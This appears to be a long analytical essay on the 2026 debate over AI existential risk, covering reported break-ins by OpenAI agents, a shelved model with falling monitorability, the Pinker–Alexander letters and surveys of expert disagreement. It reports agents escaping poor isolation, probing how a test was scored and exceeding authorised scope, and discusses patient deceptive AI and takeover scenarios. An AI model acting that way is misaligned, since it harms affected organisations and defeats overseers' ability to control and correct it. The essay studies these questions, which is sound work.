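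The attack does count against one version of the doomers' view, in which an AI under test behaves well and waits, like Yudkowsky's patient thief. S.K. had suggested before the attack that AIs might not bother to rebel unless they knew they could escape or take over. July's agents had no prospect of taking over anything and misbehaved anyway, so people got a warning while the damage was still limited. The agents were also in the middle range that Barnett and colleagues had illustrated with Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which can't conquer the world. Yudkowsky and Soares pay little attention to this range in their division into "before" and "after". July's attack doesn't rule out that a more capable AI would behave like the patient thief.

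People may not be able to use the warnings, however. According to Singal, OpenAI noticed nothing until Hugging Face contacted it. An OpenAI agent had also entered a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, on 18 June. *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity* (Korman 2026) reports that the company told the government twelve weeks later, on 10 September, by writing to a public inbox. Barnett and colleagues' argument about iteration depends on developers noticing faults so that they can repair them. These two cases are the clearest evidence against their optimism, although both involve the same company, and a faster one might have done better.

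### A model that OpenAI did not release

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. ITPro's *AI risk decoded* attributes the decision to a fall in the model's monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Barnett and colleagues can cite this as an example of the process they described. OpenAI tested a new version, found a fault and did not release it, and strong competition did not prevent that decision. However, OpenAI can still build a successor, and a model withheld from the public can still cause harm inside the company.

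The reported reason for shelving the model is less favourable to them. They had written that models became dramatically more controllable from GPT-1 to GPT-5, and their argument depends on that trend continuing. A newer model that is harder to monitor is evidence against it. The model also resembles Sable, whose reasoning the engineers in the book couldn't read. The decision to shelve the model therefore supports the critics, but the fault behind it slightly supports MIRI. If OpenAI fixes the fault and the fix also works in later, more capable models, Barnett and colleagues will have a much better example than the ones in their essay.

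### Ordinary break-ins or a warning about AI

Zack Korman, who works in computer security, thinks the summer's breaches were familiar security failures and that people have drawn the wrong lesson from them. He argues that the doomers make such failures more likely, because companies that believe their argument may neglect security. If superintelligence means an AI clever enough to get round any security measure, then security is useless against it by definition and only alignment is left. Korman quotes an OpenAI researcher known as roon, who wrote in August that in the long run the only recourse is to make AIs not want to do bad things.

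Others have assigned blame similarly. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and says that people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning a race care less about damage along the way. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says there is little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but grants that software can do terrible damage without volition. MIRI would agree with that last point, because its argument requires an AI that reliably pursues an objective, whether or not the AI has any inner wish to do so.

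Singal, by contrast, thinks the attack was clearly a much lower-stakes example of what doomers had described, because the agents pursued their task single-mindedly and broke the law along the way without any malice.

The two readings are compatible. Leaving the agents poorly isolated was an ordinary mistake, but most software doesn't look for a way out when it is poorly isolated, and these agents did. Korman is right that better isolation might have stopped them and is worth having whatever anyone believes about extinction. But his account of the doomers is too simple. Kokotajlo, who puts the chance of failure very high, had recommended monitoring and other safeguards in May.

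Korman disagrees with MIRI mainly about what happens after a breach. He expects failures to give people many chances to learn, fight back and, if necessary, stop AI development. The podcaster Liron Shapira, in *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, asked him who would press the stop button, and said he could see nobody at the AI companies with that job. Korman answered that another company might raise the alarm and that Donald Trump could bomb the data centre. He was confident that humanity would easily defeat "a country of Einsteins", while Shapira thought that a billion such minds running at ten times human speed would win. No breach so far bears directly on that disagreement, because none has involved an AI that would be hard to switch off once people knew about it.

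AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues for a broader version of Korman's position, that warnings of extinction are sincere but wrong and that AI mainly amplifies dangers societies already neglect. A 2019 report estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries, and governments largely failed to spend it even after Covid. This is a good argument for spending the money, but it also makes it harder to assume, as Korman does, that people will learn from a warning.

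Companies could provide better evidence on the breaches by publishing how often their agents try to get past a control, as well as how often they succeed. If stronger controls reduced the breaches but the agents kept looking for other ways out, Korman would be right about the controls and MIRI about the agents. If retraining made the attempts rare, even in situations it had not covered, that would support Barnett and colleagues. Yudkowsky would object that the agents might have learnt to wait, so the count would have to include tests as realistic as those Kokotajlo described.

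## Steven Pinker and Scott Alexander exchange open letters, September to November 2026

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has dismissed fears of superintelligence since at least 2018, and the break-ins of July 2026 did not change his mind. On 20 September Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told him on X that he had "done enough calling us paranoid and preposterous" and challenged him to a public debate. Shapira says in *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright* that the stakes were $5,000 against $1,000.

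Pinker declined six days later in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026). He wrote that formal debates reduce a complex issue to two sides and reward clever put-downs, and that bets should be about predictions people can check, not an audience's vote. He offered four arguments in writing instead. Alexander answered on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on 6 October. He agreed that live debates are bad for finding the truth, but said he had wanted to read Pinker's words back to him on a stage and ask "Really? Really?" after each sentence. Pinker replied on 23 November in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay about six times as long as his first letter.

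### What Pinker had written before

Pinker's best-known early statement is a chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), his book about human progress. He argued there that intelligence is different from wanting something. He also thought that stories about paperclips and dopamine drips are self-refuting, because the engineers in them are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine and foolish enough to give it control without testing it. LeCun made nearly the same complaint to Russell a year later. Pinker also quoted Russell's remark that civil engineers don't talk about building bridges that don't fall down, they just call it building bridges. Russell was urging AI researchers to treat safety as part of their job, whereas Pinker used the remark to reassure readers.

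In *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”*, Émile Torres, who then published as Phil Torres, compared the chapter's quotations with their sources. Torres found that Pinker had taken at least two completely out of context, and accused him of attacking "a small village of straw men". In a Salon article discussed in Why Evolution Is True's *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019), Torres went further and suggested that Pinker might have concealed errors on purpose. The misused quotations are a good reason to check Pinker's other sources, but they don't affect his argument about intelligence and motives, which doesn't rely on any quotation.

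Pinker had pointed to a long history of false alarms and worried that AI safety would take resources from better causes. Freitas-Groff (2018) answered him more directly in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?*, arguing that many mistaken predictions don't prove that every new one is wrong, and that whether the money is well spent depends on whether the risk is serious, which was the point in dispute.

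In June 2022 Pinker joined an email discussion about whether ever larger versions of GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could do all the intellectual work that people do. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities, while Pinker, Gary Marcus and two others were on the whole more impressed by its blunders.

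By 2026 the dispute had become personal. Alexander accused Pinker of saying, or helping others to say, that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, and that they cannot be trusted because they lead unconventional lives. Pinker denied ever calling Alexander names, apologised for any accidental offence, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person. His earlier writing only partly supports this defence. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), he wrote that people worried about AI share "a bad epistemic habit (not to mention membership)" with parts of the rationalist and effective altruist communities, and Alexander is among the best-known members of both. But the habit Pinker described was stringing together dubious assumptions, a charge readers can check by examining the assumptions.

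Alexander had once taken a calmer view. In an essay that Stafforini quotes in *Steven Pinker*, he advised readers who had lost respect for Pinker over "all that stupid stuff about AI" to think of Pinker as a black box that sometimes produces useful arguments, and to evaluate those arguments.

### Minds as mechanisms

Pinker first argues in his September letter that doomers treat intelligence as a quantity of power, which they extrapolate from animals to dull people, clever people, AI and finally omniscience. He thinks every intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and is limited by its knowledge of the world, which it can gain only through observation and experiment.

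New Savanna's *Steven Pinker and Scott Aaronson debate the nature of intelligence and superintelligence* (2022) connects this view with Pinker's research on verbs. On his account, English speakers use a rule that adds *-ed* to produce "walked" and a memory for exceptions to produce "brought". A child who fails to remember "brought" applies the rule and says "bringed". Someone who has spent years breaking one small ability into parts has some reason to doubt that any general power improves every ability at once.

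Language models are awkward for this view because much the same training produced all their abilities. Nobody gave them a rule for regular verbs and a memory for irregular ones, or separate mechanisms for arithmetic and law. The trained network may well contain specialised mechanisms, so Pinker could be right about how it works but wrong about how its abilities will grow.

Alexander replied that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point a model will be more intelligent than people. He said his argument relied on nothing more philosophical than that.

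Alexander then listed Pinker's past doubts, beginning in 2019, around the time of GPT-2. In 2022 Marcus noticed that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander expected larger models to stop making such mistakes. By his account, Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. In 2023 Pinker observed that AI could not infer that someone alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote, "I doubt it will improve exponentially."

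Alexander was right about the trophies. The 2023 remark counts less against Pinker, since someone can doubt exponential improvement and still expect a lot of improvement. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, Pinker admitted in September that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become. His underestimate is a good reason to distrust any argument that treats a model's present blunder as a permanent limit, but it doesn't weaken arguments about other limits, such as the need for experiments.

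### Correlated abilities in people, animals and AI

Alexander's evidence that intelligence behaves like a quantity is that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call the common factor *g*, and Alexander pointed out that Pinker has defended it well in his writing. He added that researchers have found similar factors in rats, primates and birds, and that the factor may depend on little more than the number of neurons.

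Human IQ scores do not provide a scale that extends to superintelligence. They rank people against each other, with 100 as the average and 145 reached by about one person in 740. The top rank among eight billion people corresponds to a score of about 195, so an IQ of 1,000 is meaningless because it corresponds to no rank. Animals also have abilities that a common factor of intelligence does not capture. Clark's nutcracker, a North American mountain bird, hides tens of thousands of seeds each autumn and finds many of them months later, which no ape could do.

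For AI, Alexander cited a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto. He said that it found a single factor explaining about 80% of the variance in models' scores, on benchmarks ranging from grammar to software engineering. To see how strong a pattern that is, suppose that a researcher gives *p* tests and that every pair of tests has the same correlation *r*. The largest factor then explains a share of the total variance equal to

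(1 + (*p* − 1) × *r*) / *p*.

With ten tests, a share of 80% requires a correlation of about 0.78 between each pair. A typical set of IQ tests has a share of 40 to 50%, so on this measure abilities are more strongly correlated in AI models than in people.

However, the 80% figure is an average across the tests. If the factor explained 87% of the variance on nine of the ten tests and only 17% on the last, it would still explain 80% of the total, and the last test might measure the ability that matters most.

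The factor also doesn't have to be a single thing inside the model. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a common factor can appear when tests draw on overlapping sets of many small, independent abilities. Pinker can therefore accept the correlations and still hold that intelligence consists of many separate mechanisms. The distinction hardly matters for a forecast, provided that whatever makes the next model better improves most of the mechanisms together.

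A more serious problem is that the correlations partly reflect differences in the models' size and age. Suppose a school measures the height, reading and arithmetic of all its pupils from five to fifteen. One factor will explain most of the differences, because older children are taller and have had more lessons. A teacher could use it to predict that a seven-year-old will be taller and better at arithmetic next year, but not that she will keep growing at the same rate until she is thirty. Comparing models that had the same amount of training would better test whether their abilities are really correlated.

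An invented example shows how little a common factor helps predict the future. Suppose an AI's scores on three skills have risen in a straight line for five years, and a skilled person scores 100 on each.

| Skill | AI's score today | Gain per year | Time until it reaches 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 95 | 10 | 6 months |
| Legal advice | 80 | 5 | 4 years |
| Running a laboratory | 40 | 3 | 20 years |

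Any two scores that rise in straight lines over the same years are perfectly correlated, so one factor would explain all of the variance here. Yet the AI would match people at programming almost twenty years before it matched them at running a laboratory. Nobody could tell from the factor whether one of the lines was about to level off.

Alexander also pointed to the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. The index is good evidence of steady progress on the tests it includes. But Epoch AI builds it by assuming that each model has one level of ability and each test one level of difficulty, then finding the levels that best fit the results. The index therefore can't show that ability is a single quantity, although a poor fit would have counted against the idea. Alexander said the scores closely match people's impressions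 of the models.

### Cruise ships, ceilings and experiments

The best part of Alexander's reply does not depend on a common factor. In 2017 Ben Garfinkel and several colleagues published a joke paper arguing that no machine could be larger than a human, because size is not a single quantity. A snake is long but low, and a bubble has a large surface but hardly any contents. Alexander answers that words such as "big" are ambiguous in close cases but clear in extreme ones, so we can still say that a cruise ship is bigger than a person.

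If one system is better than another at every task, it is more intelligent under any reasonable weighting of the tasks. Alexander says that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 in every way. He accepts that today's AI is better than people at many things and worse at others, but expects it to keep improving until it surpasses people even at its weakest skills. This answers the charge that superintelligence is a confused idea. Whether anyone will build a superintelligence depends on how long the improvement lasts.

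Alexander thinks progress will eventually level off but sees no compelling argument for any particular ceiling, including one just below human ability. One reason to take that ceiling seriously is that language models learn largely from human writing, and a system that imitates people may stop improving once it has learnt what they know. Developers can get past this point in fields where a computer can check the answers. That is harder in diplomacy, for example, where it may take years to learn whether a decision was good and nobody can go back and try the alternatives. This suggests that AI will become superhuman in some fields long before others, and hacking could still be one of the early ones.

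The cruise ship example also doesn't address the other half of Pinker's first argument, about observation and experiment. Alexander mentioned that an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing liquids and gases. OpenAI does claim this, and it would be an extraordinary achievement, but a mathematician can solve such a problem without observing real fluids or experimenting on them.

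Medicine is different. Moderna designed its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it in December, after trials on tens of thousands of people. More intelligent designers could have saved at most two days, unless they had understood the human body well enough to predict the results of the trials. Pinker argues that nobody gets that kind of understanding just by thinking harder.

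But an AI can do experiments too, and many AIs with laboratories could run them in parallel. The need for experiments is therefore mainly a reason to expect slower progress, not a fixed limit on what AI can know. It supports Hanson and Collier, who expected people to have time to react, more than it supports anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible.

A related objection is that intelligence can keep growing, but each increase brings less power. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, Hanania describes an email discussion with Pinker that began with an article Hanania had written about such diminishing returns. Weather forecasting, for example, has a limit that no amount of intelligence would remove. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because errors grow about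 a thousandfold in ten doublings.

In a contest, though, a player only has to be better than the opponent. A chess computer can't calculate most games to the end, yet it beats every human player, who can calculate even less. Diminishing returns would make a superintelligence much less than omniscient, but MIRI's argument requires only that it be able to defeat us. Pinker therefore makes his opponents' position too easy to dismiss when he describes them as believing in "perfect omniscience".

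### Intelligence and the wish to dominate

Pinker's letter also accuses doomers of confusing intelligence with a wish to dominate. In the 2022 exchange, he mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". He has asked why nobody imagines an AI more like a woman, able to solve problems without wanting to conquer anyone.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* loved Pinker's books but was sad that he had argued about AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. The complaint is fair, since MIRI's worry, like Russell's about the coffee robot, doesn't depend on an AI having any lust for control.

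Pinker's own field offers a reason to take this worry seriously. In many primates, a male that rises in rank gets more food and more mates, so natural selection favoured males that wanted to rise. These animals now want rank for its own sake, though the desire evolved because rank helped their ancestors reproduce. Training could similarly lead an AI to want control for its own sake if gaining control often helped it score well.

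Pinker can fairly insist on that condition. Animals differ greatly in how much they care about rank because it has not always been worth fighting for. An AI trained only to answer customers' questions would gain little from controlling anything. But one that is rewarded for finishing long tasks and keeps meeting obstacles might well learn to get round them, including those that people put there deliberately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored, which has nothing to do with dominance.

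Pinker's argument from evolution also overlooks the possibility, raised by the shutdown tests, that language models imitate the people in their training text. That text contains much kindness as well as ambition, so it is unclear whether such imitation would be good or bad.

### From the paperclip machine to "AI 2027"

Pinker told Alexander that he still found most doom scenarios preposterous, "beginning with the AI paperclip maximiser that consumes our bodies as raw materials". According to IT之家, one problem is that this scenario requires an AI to pursue a single goal fanatically.

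He is right that this makes a difference. An AI whose goal is to get a hundred paperclips, and which already puts its chance of success at 99%, can gain at most one percentage point by taking over the world, and could easily lose more than that in the attempt. Only an AI whose goal is to get as many paperclips as possible has a great deal to gain. But giving an AI several goals doesn't protect people unless their welfare is one of them. An AI whose goals are unlimited paperclips, staples and drawing pins might balance all three and still give human welfare no weight.

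In November Pinker began instead with *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander helped to write, which isn't about paperclips. In the ending he quotes, a superintelligence waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty while it covers the land with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it kills almost all the remaining people with biological weapons because they have become too much of an obstacle, not because it wants to dominate them.

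Pinker then remarked that 2027, the authors' most likely year when they published the forecast, was only about six weeks away. This is misleading, because 2027 is when the AI in the scenario becomes superhuman, and the killing in the passage he quoted comes three years later. The most likely year also needn't be very likely. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and each of the next eight years 10%, 2027 is the most likely year, but the event has an 80% chance of happening later and a 50% chance of happening after 2030. Pinker did mention that the authors' median dates were somewhat later.

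He also noted that Alexander has put the chance of human extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, and compared this with the odds of Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028. The comparison helps readers grasp the size of the estimate but offers no reason to think it is too high.

### Present dangers and what to do about them

Pinker and Alexander disagree less about what to do now than the tone of their letters suggests, because someone who supports all of Alexander's proposals could also support all of Pinker's. IT之家 reports that Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously. He wants careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control. In June, Alexander put the risk of extinction at 20% and called for better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down.

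The disputed probability matters mostly for the agreement to slow down AI development, because a slowdown would delay whatever good AI can do. Outside inspections of AI companies would be worth paying for even if the only danger were cyberattacks.

Pinker also thinks that predictions of doom may do harm. In 2018 he warned about the psychological effects of hearing them repeatedly, and in September he admitted that he had not expected AI companies to release their products so recklessly. IT之家 finds it ironic that many of the people driving this race come from the community that warned about the risks. If the warnings helped to start the race, they did real harm. The studies that Häggström cited are some evidence that the warnings do not also reduce concern about AI's present harms.

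The most interesting item on Pinker's list is unconstrained AI agents. A bioterrorist or hacker who uses AI as a tool supplies the bad intentions himself. An unconstrained agent can be dangerous without such a person and, by Pinker's own argument, without any wish to dominate. Pinker therefore already accepts that an AI can do serious damage while pursuing an ordinary task. His remaining disagreement with Alexander is about how capable such agents will become and whether people will still be able to stop them.

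## What surveys and structured debates show about why the two sides disagree

Defenders of the case for friendly AI often say that critics disagree because they don't know the argument. If so, experts who know it should be more worried than experts who don't, and sceptics who study it carefully should become more worried. Researchers have tested both predictions since 2023. The first has some support, but the second failed in an unusually long test.

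### What 111 AI experts knew

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people, about a tenth of the 1,090 who were emailed. Most of those emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that paid for the survey.

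Etzioni's 2016 poll asked only about dates, but Field asked people to rate their knowledge of eight terms, four from machine learning and four from AI safety, and to say how far they agreed with nine statements about AI. These are the results for the safety terms.

| Term | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or a fair amount |
|---|---|---|
| The AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
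| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Scalable oversight means keeping control of AI systems as they become more capable than the people checking them. Coherent extrapolated volition is Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. In Field's survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well. His abstract describes this as the share who had heard of it, but others had also met the term without learning much about it.

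The answers about AI formed two clusters. People who thought that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that we can always turn a bad one off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overblown. People who expected advanced AIs to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had disagreed along similar lines in 2012. But many experts don't fit entirely into either cluster. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (78% in the paper's abstract), while 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

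Experts who knew the safety terms were less likely to see AI as a controllable tool. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Knowledge of instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that view. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

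The link doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, and some of them work on it professionally. Suppose that 20 out of 100 ordinary AI experts know what instrumental convergence is and 80 don't, and that half of each group thinks the risks are overstated. Then add ten safety researchers, about as many as Field surveyed, who all know the term and take the risks seriously. Now 10 of the 30 people who know the term think the risks are overstated, compared with 40 of the 80 who don't know it. Adding the researchers creates a gap of 17 percentage points without anyone changing their mind.

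Field's suggestion is a weak inference, because similar reasoning would support the sceptics. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others did, so one could just as easily suggest that they worry because they don't know how AI works. Experts may also understand an idea without knowing its name. Most of them hardly knew the term for the argument that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation, but 51% expected such drives to emerge.

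Field's survey included an experiment in which each person read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the nine statements again. One text was an excerpt by Russell about alignment, and another, for comparison, was a WIRED article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but too little for Field to rule out chance. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people got that far, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could detect only a large effect.

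### An hour with Soares at Harvard

Kestin and Soares (2026) measured the effect of a longer exposure to the arguments in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. In March 2026 Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put objections to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 answered the same survey before and after. They estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies carry on largely unimpeded, and their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

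Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject gave a higher estimate afterwards, and none gave a lower one. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Hearing the argument can therefore raise concern among people who are new to it, at least for an evening. But Soares was both the speaker and a co-author of the study, there was no comparison group, and some people may have felt they ought to agree with him. The audience was also unusually worried before he began, since the median answer to a similar question in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%. The link that Field found didn't appear in this audience. Before the talk, people who had read a lot about AI risk gave much the same estimates as people who had read little. A second evening with a critic as the main speaker would help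 show whether the newcomers had responded to the argument or to a skilled advocate.

### Eight weeks of argument

Sceptics who have studied the argument and still reject it matter most to the charge that critics don't engage with it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events). According to *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them.

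The institute designed its next study partly to test that explanation. It organised an adversarial collaboration, in which moderators get each side to restate the other's view fairly and to agree beforehand on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI, whom they found partly through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*).

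The two groups argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants wrote to one another on a private forum and talked in pairs on video calls, about 35 of which had a moderator. The organisers also asked the sceptics to read a long series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of the sceptics put questions to outside experts on AI risk.

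The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

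Yet both groups could restate the other's case. The worried participants knew that sceptics thought killing everyone was very hard and that too many things would have to go wrong at once. The sceptics listed rapid progress, the difficulty of alignment and instrumental convergence as the other side's reasons for worry. One sceptic, writing from the worried side's point of view, complained of the sceptics' "smug dismissiveness" about instrumental convergence.

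Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence against the idea that the groups disagreed because they hadn't engaged with each other. The evidence is not conclusive, because some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can list an argument's steps without seeing why anyone finds them convincing. The organisers had also chosen people who disagreed strongly, who are probably harder to persuade than Soares's newcomers. Still, these sceptics spent 80 hours on the case for friendly AI, which few critics will ever do, and did not accept it.

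Opponents in other adversarial collaborations rarely convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

### Where the two groups parted

Both groups thought very capable AI was likely. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would surpass human mental performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to leave people far behind, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. Of the six premises, they disagreed most about those concerning speed, the goals that training produces, and whether people could correct a failure.

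A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* objected that asking about extinction was misleading. He thought extinction perhaps five times less likely than other extremely bad outcomes. The choice of question explains some of the gap, but not most of it. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median was still 1% and the worried group's 32%. The medians were close only over a much longer period, at 30% and 40% for a range of severe harms over the next thousand years. The sceptics expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the worried group expected this in 2045.

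These forecasts reflected more general habits of thought. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after people arrived. Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 over the same kind of choice between precedents. The worried group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) used an algorithm to sort what leading optimists and pessimists had said about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast. It too concluded that the two sides disagree mainly about cause and effect and about what will happen, and little about morality.

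### What would change their minds

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and turned the best into questions that would have an answer by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid a shutdown. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

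That sounds like stubbornness, but much of it is arithmetic. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. She would raise this to 1% if such an AI appeared, and she thinks there is a 1% chance that one will. If *x* is her estimate in case none appears, her figures are consistent only when

0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × *x* = 0.1%,

which makes *x* about 0.09%. She is willing to multiply her estimate by ten, but she thinks it 99% likely that she will hardly change it at all. Someone who is confident always expects to stay roughly where they are, however open they are to surprises.

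The worried group's answers are harder to explain this way. Their median estimate was 25% if such an AI appeared and about 23% if it didn't, although they thought either outcome quite possible.

Most participants did not treat a demonstration of instrumental convergence as a crux. The worried group gave it a 65% chance by 2030 and the sceptics 14%, but on the study's measure, the median person in either group did not expect the answer to change their view. This is some evidence against the idea that experts are complacent because they haven't learnt the concept, since these participants had learnt it and argued about it for weeks.

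Each group's forecasts would be swayed more by its own peers. The worried group's median would be 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds by 2030, and 32% if they didn't. The sceptics' median would be 1% if superforecasters changed their minds, and 0.02% if they didn't. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that a change of mind among trusted people would be a sign of important new evidence. This pattern may also explain why public debates settle so little, since the two sides are waiting for different people to change their minds.

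### How much a critic has to read

Members of LessWrong used to tell critics to read Yudkowsky's Sequences before objecting. Alexander Kruel, who criticised MIRI on the forum in the early 2010s, answered that this would take him half a year and that he would rather improve his mathematics. He also asked why the requirement should stop at the Sequences and not include the mathematics of AIXI.

The member he was arguing with said it would be unfair to make atheists read every theologian since Augustine before doubting that God exists. But he also said a neurosurgeon can fairly ignore advice on technique from someone who has never studied medicine, and he admitted he wasn't sure which case AI resembled.

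One reader had thought much as Kruel did until he read the Sequences, so Kruel asked which posts had changed his mind. He looked through the list and was surprised to find none that would have done so directly. He said that perhaps the author's apparent intelligence had swayed him, or his outlook had changed gradually. His answer is honest, but someone who can't identify the argument that persuaded him can hardly blame a critic for missing it.

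Kruel's own position was no stronger. He guessed that he had read about 30 posts, and said he had found no flaws in them but felt there were huge ones. He also cited a survey in which 38.5% of LessWrong members had read at least three-quarters of the Sequences, but only 16.5% considered unfriendly AI the most fearsome risk to humanity. Someone pointed out that a person can support work on friendly AI without ranking the danger first. The survey has the same weakness as Field's, because people choose whether to read.

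AI researchers made a similar demand of people worried about AI risk. Kruel wrote to more than 400 researchers and computer scientists about the risk, and by his account many replied that his fears came from a lack of knowledge and that he should return when he had more background. One expert sent mostly insults about Yudkowsky and recommended a book on machine ethics instead of MIRI's work, though a LessWrong reader noticed that the book discusses Yudkowsky.

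A more practical standard came from a member who answered technical questions at work. He had stopped telling people to read his project's whole wiki and instead sent them a link to the page that dealt with their problem. By that standard, what critics have to read depends on what they deny. Someone who doubts that AI will improve itself quickly should read the best defence of that premise and the main replies, but can skip Yudkowsky's essays on quantum physics. Critics who call the whole case a fantasy have more to read, because they are disputing all six premises. In return, a defender who tells a critic to read more should be able to name the text that answers the objection.

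### Multiplying the premises

A critic who doubts a premise can also estimate how likely it is to be true. Joe Carlsmith did this for the whole argument in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy. He divided it into six claims about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, given that the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| People become able to build AI that plans, understands strategy and has advanced abilities | 65% |
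| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in very damaging ways | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has lost control for good | 40% |
| That loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

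Small disagreements about each premise become large ones about the conclusion. If two people both call each of six premises "more likely than not", but one puts each at 70% and the other at 90%, their estimates of the danger differ more than fourfold. Estimating each premise separately lets them find out where the difference comes from.

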